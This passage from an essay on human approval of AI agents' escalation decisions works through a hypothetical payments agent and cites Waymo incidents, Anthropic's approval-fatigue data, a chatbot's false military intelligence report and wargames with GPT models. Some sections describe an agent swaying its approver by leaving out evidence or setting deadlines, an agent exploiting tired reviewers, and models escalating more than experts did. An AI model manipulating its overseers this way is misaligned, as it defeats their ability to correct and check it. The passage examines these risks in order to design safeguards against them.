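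The three emergency stops the passenger had to make are more informative, because each time the pedestrian said afterwards that they had deliberately tested him and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three stops in 540 crossings is not many, but the pedestrians were volunteers who could gain only a few seconds.

Evidence from the streets is mostly anecdotal. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a senior director at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says that overly passive cars become disruptive and that Waymo had to make them "confidently assertive" to expand in San Francisco. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports the company's claim that assertive driving is also safer because other people can predict it, but SFist had not seen Waymo's data.

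Waymo's cars still stop when someone stands close to them, and some people exploit this. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), drawing on The New York Times, describes a man who punched the windows of a car in San Francisco for six minutes with three passengers inside. Waymo's support staff told them to stay put. The car drove off only when the man was distracted and stepped far enough away. But driving at him might have killed him. A passenger in a similar incident in Los Angeles said he had felt safer than with a human driver, who might have panicked and made him hand over his wallet.

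An opponent can make a machine pause with much less than an attack. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* reports that residents of a cul-de-sac put out a traffic-calming sign, which confused a dozen or more Waymos and made them pile up. It also describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin, so a machine's caution can harm other people. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites research on "the halting problem", in which other road users can't tell whether a stationary car is yielding to them.

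None of this amounts to the gridlock that Millard-Ball imagined, and Waymo was planning to launch in 20 cities in 2026. But Waymo had also made its cars less passive, so its growth doesn't show that a machine can always yield and still get its work done.

In San Francisco, the attacker decided how long the car stood still. The payments company should not give its opponents that power. If its agent pauses a job for ten minutes whenever malformed requests arrive, an opponent can stop the job all day by sending 144 bursts, one every ten minutes. If each pause is half as long as the one before, the pauses add up to less than 20 minutes, however many bursts arrive. When the pauses become too short to protect anything, the agent can move the job to a machine that the retailer's requests can't reach, or refer the problem to the manager. It shouldn't resume a job that would expose customers' data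 just because it has used up its pauses.

### Small concessions with the power to hit back

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), a way to reduce tension without trusting the other side or giving in to it. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule, and invites the other to do something similar. It makes the first concession whatever the answer, and keeps trying for a while if there is none. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. The side that started the process always keeps its ability to retaliate, and responds firmly if the other tries to take advantage.

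Osgood was writing about the Cold War, and supporters of GRIT often point to 1963. In June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. The Soviet press printed his speech, Khrushchev said he would stop producing strategic bombers, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment", but it wasn't a controlled experiment, since both leaders had just been through the Cuban missile crisis and had other reasons to want a treaty. The United States had also finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before, so it gave up little by stopping.

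GRIT uses the same two powers as the asymmetric rule but is stricter about how the agent concedes. The payments agent would choose its own concessions instead of granting whatever an opponent demands, so sending more demands would gain the opponent nothing. It might offer three $50 credits in the first week, and offer more only if the retailer did something useful in return, such as fixing the faulty machine. A retailer that never reciprocated would get $150, compared with up to $7,000 in the same week under the $1,000 daily cap alone.

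An opponent can fake reciprocation by answering the agent's increasingly valuable concessions with minor ones. The agent therefore has to compare what each side has given, which is harder than counting replies.

The agent also has to be able to take a concession back. Suppose the manager has approved slowing the retailer's requests, and the agent restores normal speed as a gesture. If the bad traffic returns and the agent needs fresh approval to slow the requests again, the gesture has left the company in a weaker position, and next time the manager may tell the agent not to make one. Her original approval should let the agent reimpose the same restriction, and nothing harsher, until a fixed date.

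## Whether human approvers stop bad escalations

In the example of 1,000 incidents, the manager grants 90% of the agent's justified requests to escalate and only 20% of the unjustified ones. The rule's benefit comes from the difference between those two rates.

If the manager instead approves 95% of all proposals, justified or not, 45.1 of the agent's 47.5 unjustified proposals become false escalations. She also rejects 2.25 of the 45 justified ones, which raises missed responses from 5 to 7.25. If a false escalation counts as 100 units of loss and a missed response as 10, the total loss is 4,585, compared with 4,800 for the agent acting alone and 1,045 with the discerning manager.

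Because her answer no longer depends on the request, the company's loss is 95% of the loss from letting the agent act alone (4,800) plus 5% of the loss from never escalating (500). This weighted average can't be lower than the smaller of the two losses, so one of those policies would do at least as well without waking anybody, however much loss each kind of mistake causes. If a missed response causes a loss of 100 units and a false escalation 10, she makes things slightly worse, raising the total from 975 to 1,176.

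### Approving code and approving attacks

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. Their position paper reviews several decades of research on automation and reports no experiment of its own. They describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who face a stream of requests stop reading them closely, and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Skills also fade, so a manager who has let the agent diagnose every burst of bad traffic for a year will be out of practice when it gets one wrong.

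They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent asks for permission while it is still carrying out a plan. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how well approvers do.

The best measurements of how often people approve agents' requests come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar step. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless.

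A better test is to give approvers a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated checker blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved and let through six that they stopped. Using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, which weakens the case for making human consent the main safeguard.

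Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In Anthropic's earlier test, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent overstepped, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

The next table applies the testers' refusal rates to the 1,000-incident example, counting a false escalation as 100 units and a missed response as 10. It assumes a coding-style approver grants 97% of justified requests.

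| Approver | Unjustified requests granted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None; the agent acts alone | 100% | 4,800 |
| Grants 95% of everything | 95% | 4,585 |
| Performs like a tester after 50 requests | 95% | 4,576 |
| Performs like a tester early in a session | 83% | 4,006 |
| The discerning manager | 20% | 1,045 |

This evidence all comes from coding and may not apply to conflict. Programmers see dozens or hundreds of requests a day and almost never have a reason to refuse. The manager would see about 9 requests for every 100 incidents and should refuse roughly half of them, which ought to keep her more alert. A bad approval could also lose her a customer, whereas the testers worked in a mock environment where their approvals could do no damage.

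However, the manager's decision is harder than the programmer's in one respect. A programmer can see from the text of a command that it will delete a database, but the manager can't tell from the text of a request to disable the retailer's servers whether the retailer meant any harm.

The coding data also suggests that pre-authorisation can widen quickly. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without an approval request. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

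### A false report about a Chinese ship

Few experiments have tested automation bias in security decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result is better evidence of who needs training than of how trained officers behave.

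A recent military case shows the problem under real pressure. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that, during the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report had claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises CNN's account of what happened:

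1. An analyst in US special operations used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the error and stopped.

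One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". The sources are anonymous, the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. He contrasts it with the usual image of a human in the loop, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false and didn't pass it on. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out where their information came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

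The label fits the analyst, who trusted a chatbot, better than the officers who prepared the raid. Those officers trusted a document in the usual format, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. Warning the officers about over-trusting AI might not have helped, because they may not have known that AI was involved.

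The case also gives the rule some support, because people did stop the raid, and a machine authorized to act on the report might not have waited long enough for anyone to look again. But they nearly failed, and the public account doesn't explain what prompted the second look, so the case doesn't show a company how to build a safeguard that doesn't depend on someone happening to become suspicious.

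Keating adds two cases in which nobody caught the mistake. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked bombing targets in Gaza and was wrong up to 10% of the time. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Outdated data was the likely cause, though AI's role is still in question. American targeting rules include a step for checking the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that step as optional and says it is unclear whether anyone took it before the Iran strikes.

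### How the agent shapes the answer

The payments agent decides what its manager sees, which options she has and how long she has to choose. It can use each of these to push her toward approving an escalation without telling her anything false.

| | A request that pushes toward yes | A request that leaves the question open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "The retailer has sent 4,000 malformed requests" | The same, plus "The retailer installed new software four minutes earlier" |
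| Options | Disable its servers, or do nothing | Disable its servers, phone its engineer, or keep our machines isolated |
| Deadline | "Reply within three minutes" | "Isolation is holding. Our losses are small until about 3 a.m." |

Leaving out evidence can be enough on its own to get a bad escalation approved. About 49% of the agent's proposals are justified, so the manager should start with a 49% estimate that the traffic is hostile. Suppose the logs contain four signs of an attack, each of which doubles the odds that the traffic is hostile, and four signs of a fault, each of which halves them. If she sees all eight, they cancel out and her estimate stays at 49%. If she sees only the four signs of an attack, her estimate rises to 94%, above the 91% approval threshold calculated earlier for this case. She would then approve an escalation that the full evidence doesn't justify, despite reasoning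 correctly from what she saw.

An agent can learn to exploit its approvers without intending to. If its developers train it on approvals, it will learn to write whatever requests managers approve, and a tired manager approves short, confident ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of loop, and add that an agent that can predict what a reviewer won't inspect could choose its explanations or timing accordingly. They present this as a risk to guard against and don't measure how often it happens.

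Anthropic found something similar with its automated checker. It gives the checker the user's instructions and the exact command, but removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. The checker was worse at catching overstepping when it also read those messages and the output of the agent's tools. A human may not react the same way, but the payments company could easily copy the idea by showing the manager the proposed action and the raw logs first, and the agent's explanation only after that.

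The company should also set the deadline itself rather than let the agent set it. It can calculate the deadline in advance from how fast each kind of attack does damage, and list the milder options in a fixed form that the agent can't shorten.

### Are humans the more restrained party?

Requiring human approval for escalation would be pointless if people were more eager to escalate than their agents. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, made one of the first direct comparisons between the two. An early version of its war game had 107 national security experts, half the later number, in 21 teams. The teams advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the first move, they set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had killed members of China's maritime militia, and the teams planned the response. GPT-3.5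 and GPT-4 simulated teams playing the same game.

GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on 8. The models were more willing than the experts to escalate in the first move, but the second move showed no clear pattern. GPT-3.5 was also more willing than the experts to let the weapon fire automatically.

Teams could choose to hold fire unless the president approved firing. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, including avoiding escalation, GPT-4 chose that option less often. Given the same priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often. So telling a model to avoid escalation doesn't guarantee that it will leave the decision to a human, at least with models of that age.

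Both models are now several generations old, so the result may not apply to current ones. Lamparth and colleagues also mention that earlier American attempts to replace human players in war games with computer models led to more nuclear use. The newer simulations from 2026, such as Payne's, did not have humans play the same game, so they show that current models can be aggressive, but not that people would have been calmer.

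People have reasons to escalate that an agent may lack. The manager may be furious with the retailer after a bad month, or her chief executive may have promised the board a firm response. She also has a reason to approve escalation to avoid blame, because if she refuses and the company loses money, everyone can see it was her decision, but nobody notices a quarrel that her refusal prevented.

If the manager can only answer the agent's requests, the worst she can do is approve them all, which brings the total damage back to 4,800. But a manager can usually give orders too. In the 1,000-incident example, the agent proposes nothing in 902.5 of the accidental incidents. If she orders an attack in only 2% of the cases where the agent proposes nothing, she adds about 18 false escalations per 1,000 incidents and catches one extra real attack per 10,000. Even if she judges the agent's requests well,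 the total damage rises from 1,045 to about 2,850.

The asymmetric rule doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only the agent, not its principal. A company could require a second person's consent for any escalation that the agent didn't propose. It could also have the agent record its objections, although giving the agent a veto would raise much larger questions about who is in charge. Mitchell and colleagues recommend against approvers who benefit from saying yes, and the same reasoning applies to approvers with a grudge. The person who negotiates the retailer's contract is probably the wrong person to decide whether to attack the retailer.

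### A flood of provocations

An opponent can make a good approver worse by overloading her. Suppose she needs four minutes to review a request properly, and so can handle 15 an hour, but an opponent stages enough suspicious incidents for the agent to send her 20 an hour. After an hour, five requests are waiting and a new one takes about 20 minutes to reach her. After three hours, it takes an hour, and many attacks would be over by then. To keep up, she has to spend three minutes on each request instead of four, and if she is like the coding testers, her attention will also be fading.

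If an intruder on the retailer's machines wants the two companies to fight, he needs only one bad approval. If the manager grants 20% of unjustified requests and judges each one afresh, ten requests give him an 89% chance of getting at least one through, and three give him nearly 49%. A refusal therefore has to count against later requests that rest on the same kind of evidence, or an intruder who keeps asking will eventually get a bad request past even a careful approver.

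A thief would prefer that the human approver stop believing the agent, because he then wouldn't have to hide real evidence from her. After 40 false alarms, she may reject the 41st, even though it is real. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has described a related problem with AI-made deception. He said that simple AI tools in hostile hands are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One (2026).

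Grouping requests helps with both. Instead of sending a request for each burst, the agent could send one per opponent that covers everything since the last decision, with the most harmful incident first. A hard limit on requests would be riskier. Claude Code, for example, switches from its automated checker back to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the payments agent stopped asking after three refusals, a thief could provoke three refusals and then start stealing, and the agent would not ask to escalate.

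### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The simplest remedy is to ask approvers less often. The coding test supports this, since testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands at first but only about 5% as the requests accumulated. But they were poor reviewers even at the start. In the table above, a fresh approver costs the company 4,006 and a tired one 4,576, so rest closes only about a sixth of the gap between the tired approver and the discerning manager.

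A source of evidence that the agent doesn't control could help much more, even if the approver has no judgment at all. Suppose the manager must phone the retailer's engineer before deciding, must refuse if the engineer confirms a fault, and otherwise still grants 95% of requests. If the engineer can confirm a fault in 70% of the accidental cases, false escalations fall from 45.1 to 13.5, and the total cost falls from 4,585 to about 1,430. A hostile retailer would lie. If it talked her out of half of the justified responses, the total cost would be about 1,640, still far below the cost without the call.

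Those percentages are invented, and none of the sources here describes an experiment that gives approvers an independent check and counts their mistakes. There is some historical support for such a check, since American officers who phoned the radar sites in 1979 found that there were no missiles. The manager must take the phone number from the company's own records, because an intruder could put a false one in the request.

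Another proposal is to make the approver think before she sees the agent's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), though not in a conflict. They gave 199 people AI advice about swapping ingredients in meals. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only an explanation, but people liked the most effective ones least. A company that changes its approval screen in response to managers' feedback may therefore remove the features that reduce over-reliance.

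Giving the manager a case against acting is still only a proposal. The agent, or preferably a separate model, would set out the best innocent explanation for the traffic. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software could help warning crews by spotting sensor readings that suggest a fault, and the same method could look for signs of a broken program at the retailer. But a model that shares the agent's blind spots will make a weak case against the agent's request. If the objection appears in the same words every night, the manager will soon stop reading it.

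If two approvers are each as discerning as the original manager and judge independently, false escalations fall to 1.9 and missed responses rise to 13.6, for a total of 326. That is better than even the outright ban, which totals 500. But if each approver grants 95% of all requests, good or bad, the total is 4,381, hardly better than with one such approver.

The benefit of a second approver also depends on the two approvers having separate information. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid, and as likely to miss a fault that the aid failed to report. Training people about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. For the payments company, this suggests giving one manager the agent's request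 and the other only the raw logs and the retailer's phone number, though this arrangement still needs to be tested.

Finally, the company can audit its approvers by sending them requests it knows are false. Mitchell and colleagues call these *canaries* and suggest that an approver who misses one should get a break, a change of duty or retraining. Anthropic's planted commands show that this method can measure weak review, at least in coding, but not that regular audits improve review.

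Ten planted, unjustified requests are enough to learn something about a manager. One who refuses 80% of unjustified requests will catch at least seven of the ten about 88% of the time, while someone who performs like the average coding tester would almost never catch that many. The software must block a planted request even if the manager approves it, and the company should tell her afterwards so she can learn from it. The company should also plant some justified requests, based on real past attacks. Otherwise a manager could get a perfect score by refusing everything, and the company wouldn't find out until a real attack went unanswered.
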